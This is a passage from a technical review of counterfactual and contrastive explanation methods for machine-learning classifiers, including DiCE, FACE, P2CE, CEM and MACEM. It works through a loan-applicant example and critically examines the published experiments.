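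Wachter and colleagues solved the problem with Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks. It follows the gradient, so the search in this form is hard to run with query access alone. It can also get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its surroundings. They therefore started from several random points and kept the best result. (The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that fool a classifier.)

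The result depends heavily on the distance. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues proposed

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values in the data and the feature's median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of age on a common scale, so a change of a given size adds less to the distance when the feature varies widely between people. A few extreme values affect the MAD less than they affect the standard deviation.

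The distance favours sparse answers, which change few features, because it adds up absolute differences. The scaling affects which features those are. Suppose the output has to rise by 2, and one unit of feature A raises it by 2 while one unit of B raises it by 1. Changing A alone by one unit gives a distance of 1, and any mixture of A and B that achieves the same rise gives a larger distance. If the distance squared the differences, the best answer would be 0.8 units of A and 0.4 of B, with a distance of 0.8 instead of 1 for A alone. Squaring gives small changes very little weight, so the answer spreads over many features.

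Wachter and colleagues showed this effect on law students' records. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average prediction. With squared, unscaled differences, the search gave race meaningless fractional and negative values. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead proposed meaningless grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade average stayed the same for all five students. Three of the counterfactuals changed only the LSAT score, while those for the two black students changed both the LSAT score and race.

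This is direct evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. But the three counterfactuals that did not change race do not show that it was irrelevant for those students. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

The scaling doesn't suit yes/no features. If fewer than half of all applicants have a guarantor, that feature's median and MAD are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. Mothilal and colleagues use the scaled distance only for numerical features and count any change of category as a distance of 1.

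### Several answers to one question

Five of the eight possible applications to the lender lead to approval, so the applicant has five counterfactuals. Three of them include an unnecessary change, such as paying off the debt as well as adding a guarantor. The other two are to add a guarantor, or to clear both the late payments and the debt. These two are equally true and have no features in common. With numerical features there may be infinitely many counterfactuals, since a lender might approve a continuous range of incomes and debts.

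Counting the changes makes adding a guarantor the closest answer. The same formula gives the other answer if adding a guarantor counts as three changes because finding one is hard. In larger models, the random starting point can also affect the answer. Wachter and colleagues didn't think the closest answer was always the most helpful. It might correctly name a fact the person cannot change when another counterfactual names something she could, so they recommended giving several.

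Mothilal and colleagues built a method for this, known as DiCE. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, ..., cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The term yloss penalises candidate counterfactuals that don't reach the desired class y. If the target is 1, Wachter and colleagues' squared term penalises any output below 1, even though the usual threshold is 0.5, so it can lead to larger changes than necessary. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73.

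K is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Its determinant rewards variety. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

For the rejected applicant, we set k = 2 and measure distance as the share of features that differ. "Add a guarantor" and "clear late payments and debt" are at an average distance of 1/2 from her application. They differ from each other in all three features, so s = 1/2 and the determinant is 0.75. If the second answer is instead "add a guarantor and clear late payments", the average distance is still 1/2, but the two answers differ in only one feature, so s rises to 3/4 and the determinant drops to about 0.44. The first pair, which contains no unnecessary change, therefore scores better on DiCE's objective. If λ₂ were zero,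 the best pair would be "add a guarantor" twice.

A user can also restrict the search, for instance by setting a maximum income or listing the features that may change. The original version of DiCE needs a model with a usable gradient, but later versions only need to query the model.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine desirable properties of counterfactuals and prove that some are incompatible. No method can always return an answer while using only values the person doesn't already have and guaranteeing that nobody with those values gets the original class. For example, clearing her late payments would get an applicant with no debt approved, but the same model rejects other people without late payments because they have high debt. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and place nearly all existing methods in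 one type, which gives new values that are enough to change the decision for one particular input.

### Typical and reachable answers

A small change can lead to an application that no real person would submit. In 2019, Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise proposed prototype guidance to make counterfactuals more typical of the target class. Their method can use an encoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers. It averages the compressed versions of nearby examples of the target class to get a prototype, then adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the prototype and the compressed counterfactual. If most approved applicants have no late payments, no debt and no guarantor, this penalty favours clearing the late payments and the debt over adding a guarantor, even though that takes two changes instead of one.

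FACE, which Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, also checks whether a path leads from the person to the answer. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) describes it as returning the nearest training example of the target class, measured along paths through dense regions of the data. FACE links similar training examples into a network and treats links as shorter where examples are common. The applicant would get the profile of a real approved borrower, connected to her own by a chain of similar people. She may not be able to follow that chain, because the next person in it may be, for example, a year younger. Someone has to rule out such links.

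### Showing the trade-offs

No single distance captures what everyone finds easy, since some people would rather make one large change and others several small ones. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) therefore uses three measures: the average change in the numerical features, the largest such change, and the number of features changed. It returns a set of Pareto-optimal answers, meaning that no other answer is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

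If the loan applicant counts only changes, adding a guarantor is the single best answer. If she also counts how many other people must agree, adding a guarantor requires one change and one person's agreement, while clearing her late payments and debt requires two changes but nobody else's agreement. Both options are then Pareto-optimal because each is better on one count, and she can choose between them.

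P2CE searches a grid of possible feature values. Ten values for each of d features give 10ᵈ combinations, so it changes one feature at a time and drops lines of search that can't lead to a useful answer. For example, it drops a line when an answer already found is at least as small on every measure of change, because further changes only increase those measures. It also does so when the remaining features could not raise the score past the threshold. To estimate how far they could raise it, P2CE takes the largest SHAP value each feature reaches in a large sample. A separate outlier detector excludes answers that look unlike the data.

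De Oliveira and colleagues compared P2CE with an older search, MAPOCAM, and with a version of DiCE that only needs to query the model, on three datasets and two types of model. MAPOCAM found slightly better trade-offs in most of the six comparisons and clearly better ones in one, partly because P2CE excludes outliers and partly because its SHAP estimates can be wrong. P2CE was usually faster. For a neural network trained on Taiwanese credit-card data, it took less than a second per person, while MAPOCAM took nearly two minutes. Between 1% and 11% of P2CE's answers were outliers, compared with 4% to 58% for MAPOCAM and 20% to 93% for DiCE. The detector used to identify these outliers was closely related to the one P2CE uses, which probably helped P2CE's results.

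One example is an unmarried person in US census data who has no degree and works 30 hours a week, and for whom the model predicts a low income. Two of DiCE's four answers require a 97-hour week. P2CE's three answers look more ordinary. They are a 52-hour week, a degree, or a 36-hour week with a capital gain of 7,520, but each also requires the person to be married. Married people with degrees are common in the data, so the outlier detector does not exclude these answers, but marriage is still not a sensible recommendation.

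### Hidden assumptions about feasibility and cost

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this kind of problem the subject of *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant's late payments lie in the past, and she can only wait for them to drop off her record.
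- The distribution of the data shows how costly different changes are. Dividing by the MAD makes a change cheap if people differ widely in that feature, but people also differ widely in age.
- A feature matters only to this decision. Marriage and longer working hours affect much more of a person's life than a credit score.
- The model stays the same, gives only two possible outcomes, and never penalises someone for going further in the recommended direction.

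Barocas and colleagues also object that whoever selects the explanation gains unchecked power. A lender that likes guarantors could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that finding one would change the decision, and never mention that reducing their debt could change it too.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent and uses no causal model, although in reality a new job may change income and length of employment together. They argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. This argument is convincing for finding errors in a person's records, since a wrong entry for income need not come with a wrong entry for age. It is less convincing for advice about what to do next.

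Mothilal and colleagues agree with the objection that distance may not reflect how hard a change is to make. A university degree is hard to obtain however many people in the data have one, and they know of no standard distance that accounts for this. They let users weight features and restrict changes, and propose filtering out answers that break known causal rules, such as one in which a person gains a degree while getting younger. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera (2021) went further by proposing to search for actions in a causal model, which also accounts for each action's effects on other features. This requires the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues hoped to do without.

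These replies reduce the problem of feasibility only if someone supplies the missing information, such as whether the applicant's brother would act as guarantor, which she knows and the lender does not. A counterfactual that she cannot act on is still a true statement about the model, so the feasibility objection is stronger against counterfactuals as advice than as explanations. The objection about power applies to both uses, because a lender that reports one of several counterfactuals decides which of her features she will blame for the refusal.

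## Naming what is present and what is absent

Telling the rejected applicant only that a guarantor would have got her the loan leaves out why she needed one. The contrastive explanations method (CEM) of Dhurandhar and colleagues is meant to account for both what she has and what she lacks. Every explanation takes the same form: the input belongs to class y because certain features are present and certain others are absent. For the applicant, the explanation could be that the lender rejected her because she has late payments and no guarantor.

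"Explanations Based on the Missing" gives the example of describing a man called Steve as the tall one with long hair and no glasses. Bob is also tall with long hair, but he wears glasses, so mentioning their absence distinguishes Steve from him. Steve lacks countless other things, so CEM looks for the smallest set of absences that separates an input from the closest other class.

Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives (PNs), whose absence is evidence for the predicted class, from the negative weights in a LIME explanation. A negative weight marks evidence against the class, such as the flu patient's lack of fatigue. They think someone who asks why an input got class y is more interested in the evidence for y than in the evidence against it.

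In the lender example, this distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because both the linear fit over all eight applications and SHAP with independent features treated the applicant's missing guarantor as evidence for rejection. Unlike a PN, however, neither attribution shows that adding a guarantor, and changing nothing else, would reverse the decision.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues and published the reviews. All three reviewers liked the idea, but two questioned how new it was. One of those two named two earlier methods for images that also highlighted features whose absence supports a class.

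### The two objectives

CEM runs two separate searches. To find a PN for an input x₀ with class t₀, it looks for the addition δ that minimises

c·f⁻(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term contains a hinge loss, which rewards a change of class:

f⁻(x₀, δ) = max{[Pred(x₀ + δ)]ₜ₀ − maxᵢ≠ₜ₀ [Pred(x₀ + δ)]ᵢ, −κ}

The loss is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the scores are 5 for "reject" and 3 for "approve", the loss is 2. It falls as this difference shrinks and stops falling once another class leads by the margin κ, so this term doesn't push the search toward a larger lead. The weight c sets how much the loss counts relative to the other terms.

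The next two terms form the elastic net, a penalty on the size of δ. The sum of absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁, favours changing few features, for the same reason that Wachter and colleagues' distance does. The sum of squares, ‖δ‖₂², discourages any single large change.

In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error suggests that x₀ + δ is far from the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. Without a good autoencoder, one sets γ to 0, which removes the term.

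The search for a pertinent positive (PP) minimises

c·f⁺(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

with the hinge loss reversed:

f⁺(x₀, δ) = max{maxᵢ≠ₜ₀ [Pred(δ)]ᵢ − [Pred(δ)]ₜ₀, −κ}

Here δ is the part of the input that is kept, and the network classifies δ alone. The loss is low if the network still assigns δ the original class. The elastic net now penalises δ, so the optimisation keeps as little of the input as possible.

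The PN search may only add what the input lacks, and the PP search may only keep what the input has. This is clear for yes/no features, but one reviewer asked how it applies to continuous ones. In the paper's description of the algorithm, the PN search may raise any pixel by any amount between 0 and 1, so it can also brighten a pixel that is already grey. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) later stated the rule in terms of distance, requiring a PP's values to lie no farther from their base values than the input's do, and a PN's values to lie at least as far away.

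### How the search runs

Dhurandhar and colleagues solve both problems with projected FISTA, a fast method for objectives that contain an absolute-value penalty. Let g be the objective without the term β‖δ‖₁. Each round computes

δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[S_β(y⁽ᵏ⁾ − αₖ∇g(y⁽ᵏ⁾))]

y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + (k/(k + 3))(δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − δ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

For a PN, this amounts to the following steps:

1. Start with no change, so that δ and y are both 0.
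2. Compute the gradient of g at y and take a step of size αₖ downhill.
3. Apply S_β, which moves each entry towards 0 by β and sets it to exactly 0 if it was within β of 0. With β = 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and an entry of 0.07 becomes 0.
4. Apply the projection Π, which moves any entry outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. A negative entry would delete something, so it becomes 0.
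5. Go a little further in the direction of the last move, project again, and return to step 2.

Step 3 makes the explanation sparse, and step 4 enforces the addition-only constraint.

The right value of c differs between inputs, so Dhurandhar and colleagues tried nine values for each input, starting at 0.1, with 1,000 rounds per value. If no round succeeded, they multiplied c by 10; otherwise, they chose the next value by averaging. They kept the δ with the smallest elastic-net penalty from all the rounds that met the class condition. One reviewer complained that the paper gave no reasons for its choice of c, β and γ.

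The lender's model is small enough to compare the options by hand. Let the predicted class have a score of 1 and the other class 0, with κ = 0, β = 0.1 and no autoencoder. In the PN search, leaving the application alone gives an objective value of c, and adding a guarantor gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Changing nothing gives the lower value when c is 0.1 or 1, and adding a guarantor does when c is 10. In the PP search, keeping nothing gives c, keeping only the late payments or only the debt gives 1.1, and keeping both gives 2.2. At c = 10, keeping only the late payments and keeping only the debt tie for the lowest value, so the objective doesn't determine which one to choose.

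The published algorithm could not have done this calculation, because the lender's rule jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. The paper's abstract describes explanations for a "black box classifier such as a deep neural network". CEM users don't have to read the network's weights, but step 2 needs the gradient, which someone with only query access doesn't have. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the original method assumed complete access and worked only for differentiable models. Its successor, MACEM, estimates the gradient from queries. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, likewise describe CEM as optimised for neural networks, unlike their own model-agnostic approach.

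### Inputs with no pertinent positive or negative

The definitions of pertinent positives and pertinent negatives don't depend on gradients, so we can apply them to all eight kinds of applicant. The base value of each feature is 0.

| L | D | G | Decision | Smallest PP | Smallest PN | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | approve | empty | L or D | add L or add D |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | L | G | clear L or add G |
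| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | D | G | clear D or add G |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | L or D | G | add G |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | empty | none | remove G and add L or D |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | empty | none | remove G |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | empty | none | remove G |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | empty | none | remove G |

The explanation for the rejected applicant in the fourth row is reasonable. Either her late payments or her debt would be enough for rejection if everything else were absent, and a guarantor would have reversed the decision.

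All five approved applicants have an empty PP because the model approves an applicant with no flags, so none of their features is needed for approval. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, point out that this happens whenever the all-zero input already has the class being explained. They consider an empty PP uninformative and suggest giving only the PN or forcing some features to keep their values.

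The problem affects larger models too, because any classifier assigns the base input to some class, and the smallest PP is empty for every input in that class. Even a blank image can get a class with high confidence, as the 2019 paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues notes. A larger κ may help, since the PP must then produce the class by a margin that the base input might not reach. A larger κ makes no difference for the lender's model, which gives the applicant with no flags the highest possible score for approval.

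The four applicants with a guarantor have no PN, because no addition to their applications would lead to rejection. The applicant with late payments and a guarantor was approved because of the guarantor. The closest counterfactual identifies this reason, but CEM can't, because a PN must be absent from the application and her PP is empty.

A rejected applicant can also lack a PN. Suppose the lender ignores guarantors and rejects anyone with late payments or high debt. An applicant with late payments and no debt could add only high debt, and the lender would still reject her. Removing the late payments would get her approved, but a PN can only add features. If all of a model's features are warning signs, so that adding one never helps, no rejected applicant has a PN. If the lender recorded "clean payment history" instead of "late payments", this applicant would have a PN, because she lacks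 a clean history and adding it would get her approved.

Dhurandhar and colleagues argued that PPs and PNs are more widely available than anchors, which are general rules that imply a class, and wrote that "one can almost always find PPs and PNs". In the table, only three of the eight applicants have both a PN and a nonempty PP. The claim isn't true of classifiers in general, though it is more plausible for handwritten digits, where there are hundreds of dark pixels to light up and nine other classes to reach.

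### Sufficient but not necessary

Dhurandhar and colleagues also claim that a PP shows what is "necessary and sufficient" for the class. The rejected applicant has two PPs, late payments and debt. Each is sufficient when everything else is absent, but neither is necessary, because the lender would still reject her for the other. A PP is, however, minimal, meaning that when everything outside it is absent, removing any part of it would change the classification.

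Watson and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity separately. The sufficiency of a factor is the probability that an input with the factor gets the class. Its necessity is the probability that an input in the class has the factor. If all kinds of applicant without a guarantor are equally common, late payments have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, since one of the three kinds of rejected applicant has only debt. "Late payments or debt" has a sufficiency and necessity of 1. Listing both PPs would therefore fully account for what leads to rejection in this group, but CEM returns only one.

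The sufficiency of a PP also depends on setting the other features to their base values. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the chosen features must fix the class whatever values the others take. Late payments alone don't meet this definition, because a guarantor would change the decision, but late payments and the absence of a guarantor together do. In this case, the PP and the PN together guarantee the class, but they don't always. If the lender also approved anyone who offered collateral, CEM might name the missing guarantor and leave out the missing collateral.

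A PP can also be stated as a semifactual, an "even if" statement about a change that would have made no difference. Dhurandhar and colleagues (2019) read PPs this way. In their example from German credit data, the application would have been rejected even if the person had not needed a co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. For the lender's applicant, the PP "late payments" means that the lender would have rejected her even without the debt.

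*"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) surveys psychological experiments in which semifactuals made people see a feature as less of a cause of the outcome. An applicant who hears only that the debt made no difference could be misled into leaving it unpaid, although she would need to clear both marks to get a loan without a guarantor.

### Pertinent negatives and counterfactuals

Artelt and Hammer argue that finding a PN is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They define a PN as the smallest δ, measured by ‖δ‖₁, for which the classifier gives x₀ + δ a different class y′. If x′ = x₀ + δ, the task is to find the x′ closest to x₀ with class y′, which is a counterfactual. Existing counterfactual methods can therefore compute PNs. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) also equates the two, and treats the PP as an additional part of the explanation.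 Bassan and colleagues cite CEM among the methods that look for contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that change the class when altered. These are the same as counterfactuals if distance is the number of features changed.

However, the equivalence holds only under Artelt and Hammer's definition of a PN, which lets δ be positive or negative and so drops CEM's addition-only constraint. Under their definition, "clear the late payments" would count as a PN. Under CEM's, every PN gives a counterfactual, namely the input with the PN added, but many counterfactuals don't correspond to any PN. All eight applicants in the table have a counterfactual, but only four have a PN.

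With yes/no features, CEM's constraints prevent the PP and PN from overlapping, because the PP comes from the features that are present and the PN from those that are absent. This is useful because heavily overlapping explanations may be less informative, as Artelt and Hammer say. They computed PPs and unconstrained PNs for three kinds of model on four standard datasets. With logistic regression, the PP needed only one feature on every dataset, and the PN changed that same feature. With quadratic discriminant analysis, the PPs contained between about 3 and 13 features on average, and the PNs changed all of them. Artelt and Hammer describe the overlap as relatively small, but it covered the entire PP in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

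The lender could give all three kinds of rejected applicant the same counterfactual, which is to add a guarantor. Only the PP shows that one of them needs a guarantor because of late payments and another because of debt.

Artelt and Hammer also changed the search for PPs. CEM's penalty shrinks the features that remain, so a PP may contain a much weaker version of a feature in the input. They first find the sparsest input that keeps the class, then move its remaining features back towards their original values. On the breast-cancer data with quadratic discriminant analysis, the second step reduced the average distance to the original values from 9.42 to 0.61. They also require the class to stay the same instead of only rewarding it, which makes c, β and κ unnecessary. For a linear classifier, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can quickly solve or prove to have no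 solution. However, the method can only be used when the type of model is known.

### The 2018 experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on handwritten digits, invoices and brain scans. They compared it with LIME and with layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's score back through its layers to the input features.

The digits came from MNIST, a standard image collection, and the network classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive (PP) was a set of bright pixels that looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative (PN) was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Another line would have turned a 4 into a 9. LIME highlighted most of the pixels of each digit because it worked with whole patches of the image. The positive pixels from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) mostly agreed with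 the PPs.

These pictures make a good case for PNs, since a missing line is an intuitive reason why a digit is a 3 and not a 5, but a weaker one for PPs. Without the autoencoder, the network could recognise one 2 from a small part of its tail. That fragment is informative about the network but hardly looks like a 2. One reviewer found the PPs much harder to interpret than the PNs, and objected that phrases such as "quite convincing" were subjective without measurements from a group of viewers.

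For the second test, the researchers used a large company's records of millions of invoices, which an approval team had labelled as low, medium or high risk. The features were events such as a vendor's registration with the company or its presence on a list of forbidden parties. A three-layer network predicted the label with 91.6% accuracy. Experts then judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class:

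| Method | Experts accepted the PP | Experts accepted the PN |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | not tested |
| LIME | 86.6% | not tested |

LIME and LRP don't produce PPs, so their positively weighted features took the place of PPs. CEM leads LIME by 3.7 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 45 invoices. A reviewer doubted that the lead was statistically significant. Also, 90.3% of 45 is 40.6, which isn't a whole number. The percentages may be averages over several experts, but Dhurandhar and colleagues don't report the number of experts or how they combined the answers.

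The 94.7% for PNs has no comparison figure from another method, so it shows only that the experts found the PNs acceptable. The same reviewer remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm showed them, and wondered whether people are good at judging this kind of risk. An expert can also accept an explanation because it matches sensible practice, even if the network did not rely on the features it cites.

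One of the invoices had a medium risk level. The vendor was registered with the company, but the commodity was on a list of risky goods and the vendor was in a high-risk country. CEM gave the registration and the risky commodity as the PP. The PN was the vendor's absence from the forbidden-parties lists, since being listed would have raised the risk to high. The invoice could also have moved to low risk, but CEM chose high as the foil because it was closer. Dhurandhar and colleagues present this choice as a strength. However, someone who wanted to know why the risk was medium rather than low would instead learn why it was not high.

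The third dataset contained brain scans from 147 people with autism and 146 without. For each person, the researchers measured how strongly the activity of 200 brain regions was correlated, and trained a single-layer network to recognise autism. The network was right 61.17% of the time. They reported that this matched the best published results, but always guessing autism would have been right about 50% of the time.

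They then examined ten people, five from each predicted class, and compared CEM with LRP. LIME was impractical because they had no sensible way to divide the scans into patches. In four of the five people classified as autistic, the PPs mostly involved the visual network, a group of regions that process sight. LRP found this in two of the five. For the five classified as typical, both methods highlighted the default mode network, another group of regions. Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded that CEM was better because its results agreed with earlier research on autism.

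The methods' results differ by two people. A deeper problem is that the test compares the explanations with neuroscience, although they are supposed to describe the network. The network is wrong almost four times in ten, so it probably relies on some of the wrong connections, and a faithful explanation would show them. The reviewer who doubted the invoice result also found the description of this evaluation inadequate.

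Finally, Dhurandhar and colleagues measured validity, the share of explanations that have the claimed effect on the class. They gave the classifiers each PP on its own and each input with its PN added. On all three datasets, every PP kept the class and every PN changed it. This usefully checks that the software works, but the selection rule already discards any δ that fails the class condition, so a result close to 100% is almost guaranteed. An empty PP would also pass. A second reviewer, who had expected some of this behaviour, still wanted quantitative evidence after reading the researchers' reply.

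Dhurandhar and colleagues cite SHAP but did not include it in their comparisons. They found no close equivalent of PNs in LIME or LRP, since negatively weighted features mean something different. SHAP might have provided the missing comparison for the PN results, because with a suitable background distribution it can give positive credit to an absent feature, as it did for the applicant's missing guarantor.

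## Deciding what counts as absent in tables and colour images

In images of handwritten digits, the obvious base value is 0, a black pixel with no ink. Most other data have no obvious base value. A lender can learn something about a customer from a bank balance of 0, and no loan applicant is 0 years old. In a colour photograph, 0 in all three channels is black, which could be an empty background or someone's hair. PPs and PNs both depend on what counts as absent, so anyone applying them to other data has to decide this first.

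The original CEM assumed that every feature was a positive number and that 0 was its least interesting value. Dhurandhar and colleagues dropped both assumptions in their 2019 paper on tabular data, which introduced the Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method (MACEM). MACEM handles both numbers and categories, and needs only query access to a model that returns class probabilities. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2024) later published it in an IEEE journal as *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Classification Models*.

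### Base values for tables

Ideally, a MACEM user supplies the base value of each feature. Otherwise, the method uses the median for a numerical feature and the mode, or most common value, for a categorical one. A few extreme values hardly affect the median, and it is 0 for a feature that is 0 for most people. The argument for the mode is that common values carry little information. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so a diagnosis of cancer is more informative than its absence.

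Seldon, a software company with its own implementation of CEM, is more cautious. It tells users they need domain knowledge to choose the value that counts as absent, and calls it naive to infer that value from the median or mean.

The lender's model shows why this matters. A PP may only move the applicant's values towards the base values, and a PN may only move them further away. Her explanation therefore depends on what is common among the other applicants:

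| Most applicants have | Base values (L, D, G) | Smallest PP | Smallest PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | (0, 0, 0) | late payments, or debt | a guarantor |
| only a guarantor | (0, 0, 1) | no guarantor, plus late payments or debt | none |
| only high debt | (0, 1, 0) | empty | a guarantor |

In the second row, lacking a guarantor is unusual, so it becomes part of the PP. She has no PN because all three of her features already differ from the base values and can't move further from them. In the third row, the model rejects the typical applicant, so the rejection doesn't require anything unusual about her. The model and her application are the same in all three rows. SHAP's baseline had a similar effect on her attributions.

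### Searching with queries alone

MACEM's objective for a PP resembles CEM's, but it measures distance from the base values b instead of from 0. If x is the altered input, the search minimises

c·f⁺(x) + β‖x − b‖₁ + ‖x − b‖₂² − γp(x)

The first term is the same hinge loss as before, applied to x. The optional last term replaces the autoencoder and favours inputs that are likely under p, an estimate of the data's distribution. The PN objective still penalises the size of the change to the original input.

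Since the gradient isn't available, MACEM estimates it. It takes a step of length μ in each of q random directions u₁, ..., u_q and records how much the output f changes. With d features, the estimate is

∇f(x) ≈ (d/q) Σⱼ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x))/μ] uⱼ

(The formula in the paper divides by μ twice.) In their experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues used 100 steps with 50 directions per step, so one search takes at least 5,000 queries. Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives require separate searches. The 2016 experiments with LIME used 15,000 samples per explanation, so the query counts of the two methods are of the same order of magnitude.

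The estimate gets worse as the number of features grows. Its error bound contains the factor (q + d)/q, which is 1.4 for d = 20 features and q = 50 directions but about 98 for 4,869 features, the most in any test. The bound also assumes that the output changes smoothly. The only models tested, decision trees and random forests (collections of trees), don't meet this assumption. A small step usually leaves a tree's output unchanged, so μ has to be large enough for some steps to reach a point where the output jumps.

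### Categories without a natural order

A search that moves values up and down can't be applied directly to a category such as type of housing. MACEM's frequency map therefore places the values of a category between 0 and 1 according to how rare they are. If value j occurs cⱼ times and the most common value occurs c_max times, its position is

rⱼ = (c_max − cⱼ)/(c_max − 1)

If A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once, their positions are 0, 0.5 and 1. The search can move anywhere in this range, but rounds to the nearest position before each query, so 0.3 becomes B.

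This takes little computation, but a value's rarity may be unrelated to what it means. Suppose most applicants own their homes, fewer rent, and very few live rent-free. A renter's PN could then involve living rent-free but never owning a home, because owning is the base value. Two values that occur equally often get the same position, so the search can't distinguish them.

An alternative, simplex sampling, doesn't impose an order on the values. It represents a categorical feature with three values by three probabilities that add up to 1, and averages the model's outputs for the three values, weighted by those probabilities. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.5f(A) + 0.3f(B) + 0.2f(C). Dhurandhar and colleagues think this method has a stronger theoretical basis, but it requires extra sampling every time the search evaluates the model. They used the frequency map in all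 their tests.

### When a pertinent positive becomes an "even if" statement

The PP of a handwritten digit is what remains of the image. For the rejected applicant in the German Credit data, the PP is a semifactual, which shows what could have changed without affecting the decision. Both descriptions can fit the same altered input.

*Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example. A lender rejects a 27-year-old with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. If the lender would still reject this person with a debt of 20,000, the profile with the lower debt is a PP. If the lender would approve this person with a salary of 70,000, the profile with the higher salary is a PN.

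Two IBM products use opposite rules for which features of a PP to emphasise. AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit, gives a feature more importance the further its value in the PP is from 0. Watson OpenScale, a commercial service, gives more importance to the features that change most while the outcome stays the same. The model is least sensitive to these features, as IBM's *Explaining transactions* acknowledges, so it would be a mistake to read them as the reasons for the decision.

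The choice of what counts as absent also changes PNs. For the German Credit applicant, the PN is simply a counterfactual, because they would have got the loan with more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. Two of these three changes are reductions, but in MACEM they can count as additions if they move a value away from its median or mode.

Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives are easy to mix up. The Alan Turing Institute's *Contrastive Explanation Method* gives a loan example in which an extra £5,000 of income that would change the decision is called a "pertinent positive", though by the usual definition it would be a pertinent negative.

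### MACEM compared with LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on five public datasets: German Credit, credit applications from a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, an astronomical survey, a spinal-health dataset, and a dataset for predicting whether a molecule smells pleasant. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree with a depth of at most five and a forest of 100 trees, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data.

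Every PP and PN that MACEM returned was valid. For LIME, Dhurandhar and colleagues built substitutes from its weights. For a PP, they kept the features with positive weights and set those with negative weights to their base values. For a PN, they kept the features with negative weights and reset those with positive weights. The substitutes had the following validity:

| Dataset | PP, tree | PP, forest | PN, tree | PN, forest |
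|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 96.0% | 89.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| FICO | 91.5% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| Sky survey | 58.5% | 47.3% | 25.0% | 39.8% |
| Spinal health | 33.3% | 91.0% | 44.9% | 19.2% |
| Smell | 79.2% | 74.2% | 13.2% | 19.2% |

The comparison favours MACEM because MACEM, like CEM, returns only inputs that meet the class condition, while the substitutes come from a single edit that nobody checks against the model. The PN substitute also moves values towards the base values, whereas a real PN moves them away.

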